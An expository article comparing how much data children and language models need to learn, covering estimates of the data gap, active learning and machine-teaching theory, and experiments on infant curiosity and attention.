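# Active, Embodied and Social Learning as Explanations of Human Sample Efficiency

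## How much less data does a child need than a machine?

Human sample efficiency is the ability of people, especially young children, to learn a skill from much less data than a machine uses to learn something similar. Language is the usual example. A child speaks fluently by about the age of five, after hearing tens of millions of words at most. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on trillions of words. Researchers call this difference the data gap.

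Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. A child chooses what to look at and ask about, moves through the world in a body, and has adults nearby who answer. That experience may teach more per word than text from the internet does. The child may also be a better learner, able to get more out of any experience. Most accounts allow for both explanations but differ on how much each contributes. The answer matters for forecasting AI. If children do well because of how their brains learn, engineers might find a comparable method and improve AI a great deal on existing computers. If children do well because of experience that a machine cannot easily have, better software alone may improve AI less.

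### Terms

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so two learners can be compared only at the same level. A program that recognises cats after 100 labelled pictures is a hundred times more sample-efficient than one that needs 10,000 to do as well.

Compute efficiency is how little calculation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It can differ from sample efficiency. For example, a program that goes through the same 100 pictures a million times needs little data but a lot of calculation. Engineers can count a model's calculations exactly, but scientists have only rough estimates for the brain.

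A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a learner changes in response to data, together with the learner's built-in structure. In a language model, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings so that the model predicts its training text a little better. In a child, it is the way the brain learns from experience, which nobody can yet specify.

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data in question. Some of a child's priors come from evolution and others from earlier experience. A five-year-old who learns a board game from two minutes of explanation also draws on five years of experience, so the two minutes understate how much data the child needed.

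Data quality is how much a given learner can learn from a given amount of data. It depends on the learner as well as the data, since a picture book teaches a toddler more than it teaches a law student. Good data, a strong prior and a good algorithm all reduce the amount of data a learner needs, so we can't tell from a word count alone which of them made a learner efficient.

### Counting a child's words

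Nobody has a full record of what a child hears, so researchers record some hours of a child's life, count the words and extrapolate. Later papers often reuse the estimate from Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Frank put the upper bound at about one million words a month of speech from the people around the child, or some 33,000 a day. That comes to 60 million words by age five and a little more than 200 million by age twenty.

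For the lower bound, Frank took children in homes with very little talk, who hear about 100,000 words a month, or 3,300 a day. They have heard about 6 million words by the age of five and, without much reading, about 30 million by twenty. Reading raises the top of the range, since someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. After ten to fifteen years of this, a heavy reader of twenty may have taken in 400 million words.

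By age three, the same monthly rates add up to between 3.6 million and 36 million words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) accordingly gives an upper limit of 30 to 40 million words at that age.

Other estimates are similar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) estimates that a child hears at most ten million tokens a year. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives about 50 million words by age five. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age thirteen, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page at Wellesley College, calculates a deliberately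 absurd ceiling by assuming 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for four years. The total is still only 105 million words, about twice what Frank's upper rate gives for the same age.

These are counts of words within earshot. Children overhear many of them, often with nothing in view to show what they mean, so the number of words a child can learn from is probably smaller.

### Counting a machine's words

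Developers measure training text in tokens. Frank converts these at 0.75 words per token on the blog Babies Learning Language, which is accurate enough for comparisons in factors of ten. By Frank's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a training corpus of 500 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 had 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3 and more than 32 trillion for V4, according to Kili Technology's summary of DeepSeek's technical report.

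The table converts three of these corpora into words and divides each by the human estimates.

| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 (about 375 billion words) | Llama 3 (about 12 trillion words) | DeepSeek-V4 (about 24 trillion words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 60,000 times as many | 2 million times | 4 million times |
| Five-year-old, a great deal of talk | 60 million | 6,000 times | 200,000 times | 400,000 times |
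| Twenty-year-old, little talk or reading | 30 million | 13,000 times | 400,000 times | 800,000 times |
| Twenty-year-old, heavy reader | 400 million | 900 times | 30,000 times | 60,000 times |

The spread in the table, from under a thousand to four million, explains most of the variation in published estimates. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gap is three orders and a millionfold gap is six. In 2023 Frank compared the models of that time with people aged five to twenty and reported a gap of three to five orders. The abstract of a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025), gave a gap of at least three or four orders and sometimes six. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 million to 100 million words for a young child with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for a model, which works out to four to six orders. *Reading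 Without a Reader* arrives at three to four because it compares a thirteen-year-old with Pythia, a family of research models whose corpus is only 300 billion tokens.

Estimates differ mainly because authors compare different people and models. The choice of household alone changes the estimate by a factor of ten, and the choice of model changes it by a factor of more than sixty. Confusing tokens with words, a common mistake, changes it by only a quarter.

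The growth in corpora also limits what we can infer about learning from the data gap. Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4, the gap widened by nearly two orders of magnitude because developers used more text to make better models, not because children became better learners or models became worse ones. The gap therefore reflects how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to do what a child does.

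The same caution applies to a popular comparison in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), that a human learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language. At Frank's upper rate of twelve million words a year, that is about 1.1 trillion words, so the figure expresses the size of a trillion-word corpus as time and does not show that fluency requires a trillion words.

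### Counting bytes instead of words

Words are a small part of what reaches a child. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for some years that a child receives more data than a language model if vision is counted. Le (2025) gives the arithmetic for one version of this argument in *Model Distillation*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumes that each carries ten bytes a second. Multiplying these gives about 10¹⁵ bytes. A corpus of ten trillion tokens, at roughly two bytes each, holds about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about fifty times as much.

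LeCun's more recent estimates of a child's visual intake are lower. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a rate of one megabyte a second for the optic nerve, a twentieth of the earlier figure, which reduces a four-year-old's total to between 5 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ bytes. In a talk at the RAISE Summit in Paris, covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put all the text on the internet at 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's visual intake at about the same.

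Measurements support the lower rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that physiologists recorded from seven types of nerve cell in the guinea pig's retina and scaled the result up to the million such cells in a human eye. They got about ten million bits a second, or ten bits per cell, an eighth of the ten bytes per cell in LeCun's first version. At that rate, a child's two eyes send the brain about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four. DeepSeek-V4's corpus, at two bytes a token, comes to about 6 × 10¹³. The gap of five or six orders of magnitude therefore disappears when the data is counted in bytes, since a four-year-old and a current language model have received amounts within a factor of a few of each other.

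Critics object that most of those bytes are repetition, since a kitchen, for example, looks nearly the same from one second to the next. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, divides the 22.4 trillion bits of a Llama model's training data by the 47 million seconds a child is awake in the first three years, and finds that the child would need to take in 474,000 bits a second to match the model. One retina sends about twenty times that. If more than about 95% of the retina's signal is repetition, the model has had more data than the child. That model's corpus was small by present standards, so much less repetition would be enough to put a current model ahead.

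LeCun accepts that vision is redundant and regards this as an advantage. Self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its input, works only where one part of the input can be predicted from another. There is no agreed way to decide how many examples a thousand similar views of one cup amount to. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children's object recognition with that of image models. It gives four estimates of how much a child has seen, because it is unclear whether many similar views are a wasteful by-product of natural experience or an important help in learning object names.

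Another objection is that the brain may use only a small part of this signal. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while everything a person does amounts to about ten. Ten bits a second over 16,000 hours makes 72 megabytes, a millionth of the visual total. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure, replying that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. The figure also measures behaviour, and a brain could learn from much that doesn't show in behaviour at the time. Knowing a language, however, may require very little information. The Swaddle's *Kids’ Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* describes a study, with the psychologist Steven Piantadosi as senior author, which estimated that a person must learn about 1.5 megabytes in total to master a native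 language.

Children born blind provide the clearest test of the argument from vision. They get no visual input, and a rough estimate from the 1980s suggests that touch delivers perhaps a tenth as many bits as sight. Yet Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind learn even what animals look like through language. They found that blind and sighted people largely agree about animals' shape, texture and size, and that the main difference is colour. Vision may still help sighted children a great deal, but children evidently don't need it to learn to talk from the limited number of words they hear.

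Some large models now learn from images as well as text, so a comparison between a child who sees and a model that has only text no longer fits every large model. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*.

### Comparing different skills

A five-year-old and a fully trained language model can do very different things. Half of Llama 3's corpus was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was text in several languages. A child doesn't need most of this. According to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, most three-year-olds have a vocabulary of under a thousand words, while GPT-4 outscored roughly 88% of test takers on the American law school admission test. Frank adds that researchers usually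 give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

Adults are a fairer comparison than children, and the gap in data is smaller but still there. Law school applicants pass the same test as a model after hearing and reading a few hundred million words. But the model also covers the medical, legal and programming literature in a dozen languages, which no applicant does, and some of its extra text must go towards that breadth.

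The cleanest test fixes a skill and measures how many words a model needs to reach it. BLiMP does this for grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model scores a point when it assigns that sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 0.5. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that after 300 billion tokens, a small Pythia model scored 0.744 and a larger one 0.805. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* lists models that do as well with far less data. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored 0.75 after 100 million words, and a newer design called GPT-BERT scored 0.81 after only 10 million. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model trained on ten million words, about what a talkative household provides in a year, scored about as well as one trained on more than twenty thousand times as many.

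The gap is larger for other skills. The same analysis finds that models are about equally bad at forming questions whether they are trained on 10 million words or 50 million, whereas children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of data produced incoherent text and could not learn a new task from instructions, whereas even a child who hears little speech at home can learn a board game by being told the rules. The gap in sample efficiency therefore depends on the skill, from close to nothing for some judgments of grammar to very large for learning something new from a few sentences.

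### Proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why children need so few words, and more than one could be true. In 2023 Frank listed prior knowledge, grounding in the senses, and social interaction, and added that mismatched tests may create part of the gap. *Constructing language*, a framework published in 2025 by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues, gives more weight to what the child does and how the child changes.

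Prior knowledge comes from evolution, which shaped the human brain. Some psychologists hold that infants start with "core knowledge" of objects, of agents that act on purpose, and of events. Others think infants inherit no such knowledge but have a brain architecture that leads them to it quickly. Some linguists conclude from the small amount of language children hear that much of what they know about language is innate, a related argument called the poverty of the stimulus.

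Grounding is the link between words and what the learner sees, hears or does when people use them. A child who hears "cup" while holding one learns what the word refers to, and may also learn things about cups that nobody says. A model trained only on text has to infer what the world is like from how words occur together. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics stresses that a child's senses give matching signals at the same moment, so sight, sound and touch can each help the child interpret the others.

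In active and social learning, children help produce their own experience. They crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at things, and each of these acts changes what they see and hear next. Adults respond, often in shorter sentences with simpler words, and older children ask questions to find out what they want to know. Frank loosely compares this to adjusting chatbots according to human ratings of their replies. Acting on the world does not guarantee efficiency, though. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, distinguish learning by observation from learning by action, and note that current AI methods for learning by action are notoriously sample-inefficient. They attribute part of children's success to switching flexibly between the two kinds of learning.

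The remaining possible explanation is that children are better learners than machines, or become better learners as they grow. In Rowland's framework, a child's growing social, cognitive and motor skills keep changing how the child learns. Frank's 2026 study reports that children need fewer exposures to learn a new word as they get older. A language model usually keeps the same design and training procedure throughout. Dupoux and colleagues add that a model in use learns essentially nothing more until engineers retrain it.

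Two kinds of experiment try to distinguish between these candidates. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition described in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, entrants train models on the same 10 million or 100 million words, so differences in the results come from the learner. In controlled rearing, researchers train one model design on several datasets, so differences come from the data. A shortage of recordings limits both. CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversation with children, holds about 29 million words of English, according to Feng and colleagues, from many children and many studies. A single child in a talkative home hears more than that before turning three.

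## How many examples can a good question or a good teacher save?

A child who points at things and asks about them, or whose parents choose what to show, may need fewer examples than a learner whose examples nobody chose. For simple tasks, mathematicians can calculate exactly how many fewer.

Suppose a toddler is learning how far a cup can hang over the edge of a table before it falls. The cup's position runs from 0 (wholly on the table) to 1 (wholly off it). The cup stays at any position below some cut-off and falls at any position above it. The toddler must find the cut-off to within 0.001. Each example is one position labeled "stays" or "falls".

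### Random examples

Suppose the positions are drawn at random, each equally likely. The learner guesses that the cut-off is the lowest position where the cup fell. This guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example landed in the stretch of width 0.001 just above the true cut-off. One example misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ.

If ε is the accuracy wanted, the chance of failure after n examples is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is just under e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to the acceptable risk of failure, δ, gives n = ln(1/δ)/ε. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the learner needs about 3,000 examples when ε = 0.001. Guessing midway between the highest "stays" and the lowest "falls" cuts this to about 1,500, but the number still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

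The learner gains nothing from nearly all of these examples because it could have predicted their labels. After 1,000 of them, the gap between the highest "stays" and the lowest "falls" averages about 0.002, so only about one new example in 500 lands inside it.

### Questions the learner chooses

A learner that picks its own positions can start at 0.5. If the cup falls, the cut-off is in the lower half, and the learner tries 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, which is 1/1,024 wide after ten questions. Nine questions are enough if the learner then guesses the middle of what remains. In general, it needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, with no 5% risk of failure. This is the simplest form of active learning, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the gain over random examples as an exponential speed-up.

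Choosing questions well reduces the number of labels a learner needs, but the learner may have to look at just as many examples. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* analyses a learner that can't invent positions to ask about. It collects unlabelled examples at random and asks about a few. It still has to collect about 1/ε examples, but it can sort them and search for the point where the labels change. By the count in *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can replace m random ones, so about 13 can replace 3,000. Children see far more than anyone explains to them, so for them too labels are probably scarcer than unlabelled examples.

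No other series of yes-or-no questions could do much better. A guess is good enough for any cut-off within 0.001 on either side of it, a stretch of 0.002, so the learner needs about 500 possible guesses to cover the whole range. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so eight answers can lead to at most 2⁸ = 256 different guesses, and nine answers to at most 2⁹ = 512.

Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved the general result in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of rules such that every possible rule is within ε of one of them. A learner that follows a fixed procedure needs log₂ N(ε) yes-or-no questions, rounded up, even if it can ask any yes-or-no question. Allowing it to be wrong almost half the time saves at most about one question. More informative answers can reduce the number of questions further. A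 child who asks "What's that?" and hears one of a thousand equally likely words receives about ten bits from one question.

### Examples from a teacher

A teacher who knows that the cut-off is at 0.3 can show the learner that the cup stays at 0.2995 and falls at 0.3005. Any learner whose guess agrees with both examples is within 0.001 of the truth. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, point out that two examples are enough for any level of accuracy, because the teacher can always move them closer together.

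| Accuracy wanted | Random examples (95% confidence) | Questions the learner chooses | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 20 | 2 |

Two labels carry only two bits, so the rest of the information must come from the positions of the examples. The teacher's choice of 0.2995 depends on the answer, and a position given to that precision can carry more than ten bits. A learner that chooses its own question learns nothing from the question, because it already knew what it would ask.

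The learner in this example doesn't need to know it is being taught, but one that does can learn from fewer examples. If teacher and learner both expect the teacher to show the lowest position where the cup falls, the single example "falls at 0.3" is enough to locate the cut-off. An uninformed learner would conclude only that the cut-off is no higher than 0.3.

Taken further, this idea makes teaching trivial. Teacher and learner could number all the possible rules in advance, and the teacher could then point to the fifth object to mean the fifth rule. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, excluded such codes by requiring that the examples work for every learner whose guess fits them. Their teaching dimension is the number of examples that a teacher then needs for the hardest rule in a set:

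td(C) = the maximum, over rules c in the set C, of the length of the shortest list of examples that fits c and no other rule in C.

If the cut-off can sit at any of 1,000 evenly spaced positions, the teaching dimension is 2.

The teaching dimension can also be very large for a set of rules that looks simple. For example, suppose a keyboard has 1,000 keys, and either all of them work or exactly one is dead. A teacher can show that key 400 is dead by pressing it, but showing that every key works takes all 1,000 presses, because any key left out might be the dead one. Goldman and Kearns use a set of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be only one less than the number of rules. A learner that only needs to be right about 99.9% of the keys, however, needs no examples, because it can assume that they all work.

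A learner that expects help avoids this problem. It can reason that a teacher would have shown it a dead key if there were one, and so conclude from a single working key that they all work. Zhu and colleagues describe formal versions of this, in which teacher and learner rank the possible rules in the same order of preference, so the teacher has to rule out only the rules ranked above the right one.

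### How a learner can reason about a teacher

People have rarely agreed on an order of preference beforehand. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model how a teacher and a learner could do without one, each by thinking about the other. Write T(d | h) for the probability that the teacher shows examples d when the right rule is h, and L(h | d) for the probability that the learner gives to h after seeing d. P(h) is the learner's prior, how likely it thought h was beforehand. Then:

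T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) P(h′), summed over all the rules h′.

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. The number α sets how strongly the teacher does so. At 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples, and Shafto and colleagues use 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, applied by a learner who knows how the teacher chooses. Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

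Their worked example is a game on a line of three cells. The target is an unbroken segment of one, two or three cells, so there are six possible targets, all equally likely at the start. The teacher marks two cells as inside or outside the target. Suppose the target is all three cells. If the teacher marks cells 1 and 2 as inside, the target could be those two cells or all three, so the learner gives the right answer a probability of ½. The same is true for cells 2 and 3. If the teacher marks the two end cells, the probability is 1, because a segment has no gaps. The teacher picks each pair in proportion to these probabilities, so it picks the ends with probability 1/(½ + 1 + ½) = ½, compared with ⅓ for a random teacher.

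Now the learner can infer something from the teacher's choice of examples. Suppose it sees that cell 1 is inside and cell 3 is outside. The target is either cell 1 alone or cells 1 and 2, which would be equally likely if the examples were random. If the target were cell 1 alone, the teacher would have two pairs of examples that identify it, and would pick this ambiguous pair only a fifth of the time. If the target were cells 1 and 2, every available pair would be ambiguous, and the teacher would pick this one a third of the time. The learner therefore gives "cells 1 and 2" a probability of ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + ⅕), or 62.5%. Further rounds of the same reasoning push this towards 100%, so the learner finds out about cell 2 even though the teacher never marked it.

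Adults seem to reason this way. Shafto and colleagues showed 28 students 27 lines of varying length and asked them to pick three that would teach someone else the range. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one, whereas random picks would mostly be of medium length. Another 84 people saw three lines, picked either by these students or at random. The experimenters told them either that a teacher had chosen the lines or that they had been drawn at random. People who believed a teacher had chosen them accepted a narrower range of new lines as belonging to the set, however the lines had really been picked. This separates the effect of the belief from the effect of the examples, though only for adults learning a very simple concept. Shafto and colleagues also cite evidence that ten-month-olds draw different conclusions when an adult is clearly teaching.

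### Rare targets

Halving works for the cut-off because every answer rules out a large part of what is left. Suppose instead that "yes" applies only within a stretch of the line, and the learner must find both ends. If the stretch is a tenth of the line wide, at most ten evenly spaced questions will find it, and about seven more will locate each end to within 0.001, so 24 questions are enough. If it is only a thousandth of the line wide, it could be in any of 1,000 places, and a "no" rules out just one of them, so the learner must try about 500 to have an even chance of finding it.

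Dasgupta proved that no strategy of asking about single points avoids this difficulty. It also arises when a line cuts a circle of points in two. The learner needs about log(1/ε) labels when both sides are large, but about 1/ε, the same as with random examples, when one side is very small. If the learner knows that the line passes through the centre, each side holds half the points, so neither side is rare and the learner again needs exponentially fewer labels than with random examples, even in many dimensions.

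To cover all such cases, Dasgupta defined a splitting index, ρ. Among the remaining rules, some pairs differ by more than ε. A good question eliminates a large fraction of these pairs whichever answer it gets, and ρ is the fraction that a well-chosen question is sure to eliminate. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels. The index is ½ for the cut-off and about ε for the thousandth-wide stretch.

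Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman replied that these results make active learning look worse than it is. A learner that has found no "yes" can guess that there is none, and it will often be right or nearly right. Making sure takes 1/ε labels, but a learner, including a child, can hold a correct belief without having checked it. They proved that if the learner doesn't have to know when it has succeeded, active learning needs fewer labels in the limit, often exponentially fewer, in many cases where researchers had believed it useless.

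Broader questions also avoid searching place by place. Asking "Is there any 'yes' in the left half?" cuts the 1,000 places to 500, and ten such questions find the right one. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) proves that roughly d log n well-chosen questions about whole regions are enough to label n examples perfectly, where d measures how varied the possible rules are. Infants who can only point can't ask questions like these until they learn to talk.

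A teacher removes the need to search for a positive example by showing the learner one immediately. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) similarly notes that an active learner still has to explore the boundary, whereas a teacher can guide the learner to it. So teaching should improve most on a learner's own questions when positive examples are rare.

### Unreliable answers

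So far every label has been correct. If each answer is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, so the learner needs only roughly twice as many questions and can make up the difference by repeating some of them.

Errors do far more harm when they cluster around the boundary. Suppose the cup always stays put below 0.4 and always falls above 0.6, but in between it falls either 50.5% or 49.5% of the time. The best cut-off is 0.4 if it falls 50.5% of the time and 0.6 if it falls 49.5% of the time. Either way, the best rule is wrong about 10% of the time. Putting the cut-off at the wrong end adds 0.002 to the error rate, and putting it in the middle adds 0.001. To do better than the middle, the learner has to find out which percentage is right, and needs about 27,000 trials between 0.4 and 0.6 to be 95% sure. A learner with random examples needs five times as many, because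 only a fifth of them fall in that range. Choosing examples therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of five, compared with 300 in the earlier case.

Kääriäinen (2006) gave a general form of this limit in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*. If the best available rule has an error rate of η, a learner that wants to come within ε of it can need on the order of η²/ε² labels, however well it chooses them. With random examples, the number is on the order of η/ε². For the cut-off with adversarial errors, the analysis in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) keeps the logarithmic count only while ε is well above the error rate.

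It was long unclear whether choosing which examples to label always helps when labels are unreliable. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proved that it does if answers close to a coin flip are rare enough. In 2025, Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed that condition. It proved that the main term in the number of labels needed is always smaller than with random examples, by a factor proportional to η, the error rate of the best rule. If that rule is wrong 10% of the time, choosing can cut the number of labels very roughly tenfold. Much of what children learn has vague boundaries, such as the one between "cup" and "bowl", and a learner that seeks out the hardest cases will be asking about the ones on which adults disagree.

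### What the learner has to bring

The learner could halve the line only because it assumed that there was a single cut-off. If it instead allows any pattern of "yes" and "no" across 1,000 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and it needs 1,000 questions to find the right one. A teacher also needs 1,000 examples, because any position left out could be "yes" or "no". Covering every position with random examples would take about 7,500 draws on average. Choosing the questions therefore cuts the number of examples by a factor of about seven, and a teacher can't cut it further.

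Good questions can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but they can't replace suitable assumptions. In Kulkarni and colleagues' paper, a learner with well-chosen questions needs about log₂ N(ε) labels, where N(ε) depends on which rules the learner's assumptions allow it to consider. With random examples, it needs at most about 1/ε times as many, leaving aside constants and the allowance for failure, so choosing questions can save at most that factor. Kulkarni and colleagues also proved that when the learner knows how often each case comes up, it can learn from random examples anything it could learn by asking any yes-or-no questions it liked.

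A good teacher also picks examples to suit a particular learner. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line through zero and pulls its estimate towards zero to avoid reading too much into a few points. From one point (x, y) it estimates xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. To teach a slope of 1 to a learner with λ = 1, the teacher shows the point (1, 2), which isn't on the line, and the learner estimates exactly 1. From the same point, a learner with λ = 2 estimates ⅔, and one with no pull estimates 2. Similarly, a machine that received exactly the words a parent chose for a child, without the assumptions the parent was relying on, could miss much of the benefit or even learn the wrong thing.

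## Do children choose their own experience well?

A learner that chooses its own examples can sometimes learn from ten what a passive learner needs thousands to learn, but only if it chooses well. Young infants choose mainly by looking at something or looking away, and within a year or so they can also grab, drop and point. Psychologists have tested whether infants and young children direct these actions towards things they can learn from, and whether they learn more as a result.

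### Where infants look

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured when seven- and eight-month-old infants stop paying attention. In their first experiment, 42 infants watched cartoon boxes open and close repeatedly. A toy appeared on some openings, with a probability that differed between boxes. Each sequence ended when an eye-tracker detected that the infant had looked away for one second.

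For each opening, Kidd and colleagues calculated how surprised an ideal observer would be if it had counted all the earlier ones. The observer starts as if it had already seen each outcome once, so after ten openings that all showed the toy, it gives the toy a probability of 11/12 and an empty box 1/12. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, which is 0.13 bits for the toy and 3.6 bits for an empty box.

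Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high scores, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, the score of an event with a 42% chance of happening. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Infants were about 5% more likely to look away from an event one standard deviation from the average score than from an average one. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different object in each, and the 5% figure rose to 43% when the scores also took into account which object tended to follow which.

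*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that young children also attend most to moderately predictable events. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that monkeys look fastest towards moderately surprising events. However, when the researchers modelled which event followed which, the curve relating surprise to the monkeys' looking speed became mostly flat after they controlled for other influences, whereas that kind of model had fitted best in infants.

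These findings all concern attention; Kidd and colleagues did not test whether infants learn faster or learn more by looking at moderately surprising events.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

Researchers can express curiosity as a number that a learner computes for each thing it might attend to. Engineers who build curious machines use such a number as a reward. Researchers have several candidates for this number, and each can mislead the learner.

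Novelty is how rarely the learner has met something. It draws the learner to unfamiliar things, whether or not there is anything to learn from them. For example, the static on an untuned television forms a new pattern many times a second, but there is nothing to learn from it.

Surprise is how improbable an event was, given what the learner expected. Random events never stop being surprising, so a learner that seeks surprise can get stuck on them. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, give the example of a child watching where raindrops land.

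Learning progress is how much the learner's knowledge improves as it attends to something. Researchers often estimate it by information gain, the amount by which one observation changes the learner's beliefs. Suppose a shape can appear in any of four corners of a screen, and the learner gives each corner 25%. The shape appears in the top left, so the learner raises that corner to 40% and lowers the others to 20%. The information gain is:

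0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.08 bits

If the corners are random, then after 100 appearances spread evenly among them, one more appearance changes the learner's beliefs by only about 0.0002 bits, but its surprise is still 2 bits, the same as for the first. A learner that follows information gain would have lost interest long before then, while one that follows surprise would still be watching.

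Learning progress has its own weaknesses. It can lead a learner to give up on something that is hard at the start, such as a foreign language in which it can't yet pick out a single word. It doesn't measure usefulness, so memorising a list of random numbers counts as progress. Information gain counts any change of belief, even towards a false one.

Poli and colleagues compared these signals in eight-month-olds in 2020, using a task much like the four-corner example. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places, up to 15 times in a row. In some sequences it always went to the same place, and in others it did so 80% or 60% of the time. Information gain predicted how long infants looked better than surprise or predictability did. Infants tended to look away once they had nothing more to learn from the shape.

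De Boer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger sample that included the original infants. Information gain again predicted looking time and surprise did not, although infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable. The infants moved their eyes to the likely place about 180 milliseconds sooner than to an unlikely one, so they had learned the pattern. The repeat is only partly independent, because the two studies share infants and some researchers.

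De Boer and colleagues also tested the IQ of 60 of these children at age three and a half. They had announced in advance that they would look for a straight-line relationship between information-seeking in infancy and later IQ, and found none. A more flexible curve accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ, but the relationship held only among the third of infants who were most sensitive to information, about 20 children. These results are weak evidence that curious infants go on to learn more.

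### Learning after a surprise

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested learning directly in 110 infants aged 11 months. Some infants saw a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, where a wall blocked its path. When the experimenter removed the screen, the ball was on the far side of the wall, as if it had passed through. Other infants saw that the wall had stopped the ball. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome, so both groups had the same time to study the ball.

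The experimenter then moved the ball up and down for 12 seconds while a hidden source played a squeak. Next, the experimenter moved the ball and a new toy together and played the squeak again. An infant who had linked the sound to the ball should look at the ball more than before. Infants who had seen the impossible event did, while those who had seen the ordinary one showed no sign of learning the link. The same happened when a toy hidden behind one screen turned up behind another. Whether the event was possible explained about 23% of the variation in scores, after controlling for which kind of event the infant saw.

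Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Infants who had seen an impossible event did not turn to the ball when researchers played a rattling sound the infants had not been taught, so they were not just staring at a strange object. Infants also did not learn a new toy's sound when researchers taught it to them after the impossible event, so the surprise had not simply made them more alert.

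In these experiments, adults decided what the infants would see and learn. In a fourth, 40 infants could choose how to divide a minute of play between the toy from the event and a new one. Infants who had seen an ordinary event had no preference, but those who had seen an impossible one preferred the toy from the event. They tended to bang a toy they had seen pass through a wall and to drop one they had seen hover in mid-air.

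Banging and dropping are sensible ways to test whether a toy is solid or will fall, but the toys were ordinary, so banging them could not reveal the trick. The evidence is also limited, because Stahl and Feigenson tested only ten infants per group and some results were borderline, including the extra dropping (p = 0.056).

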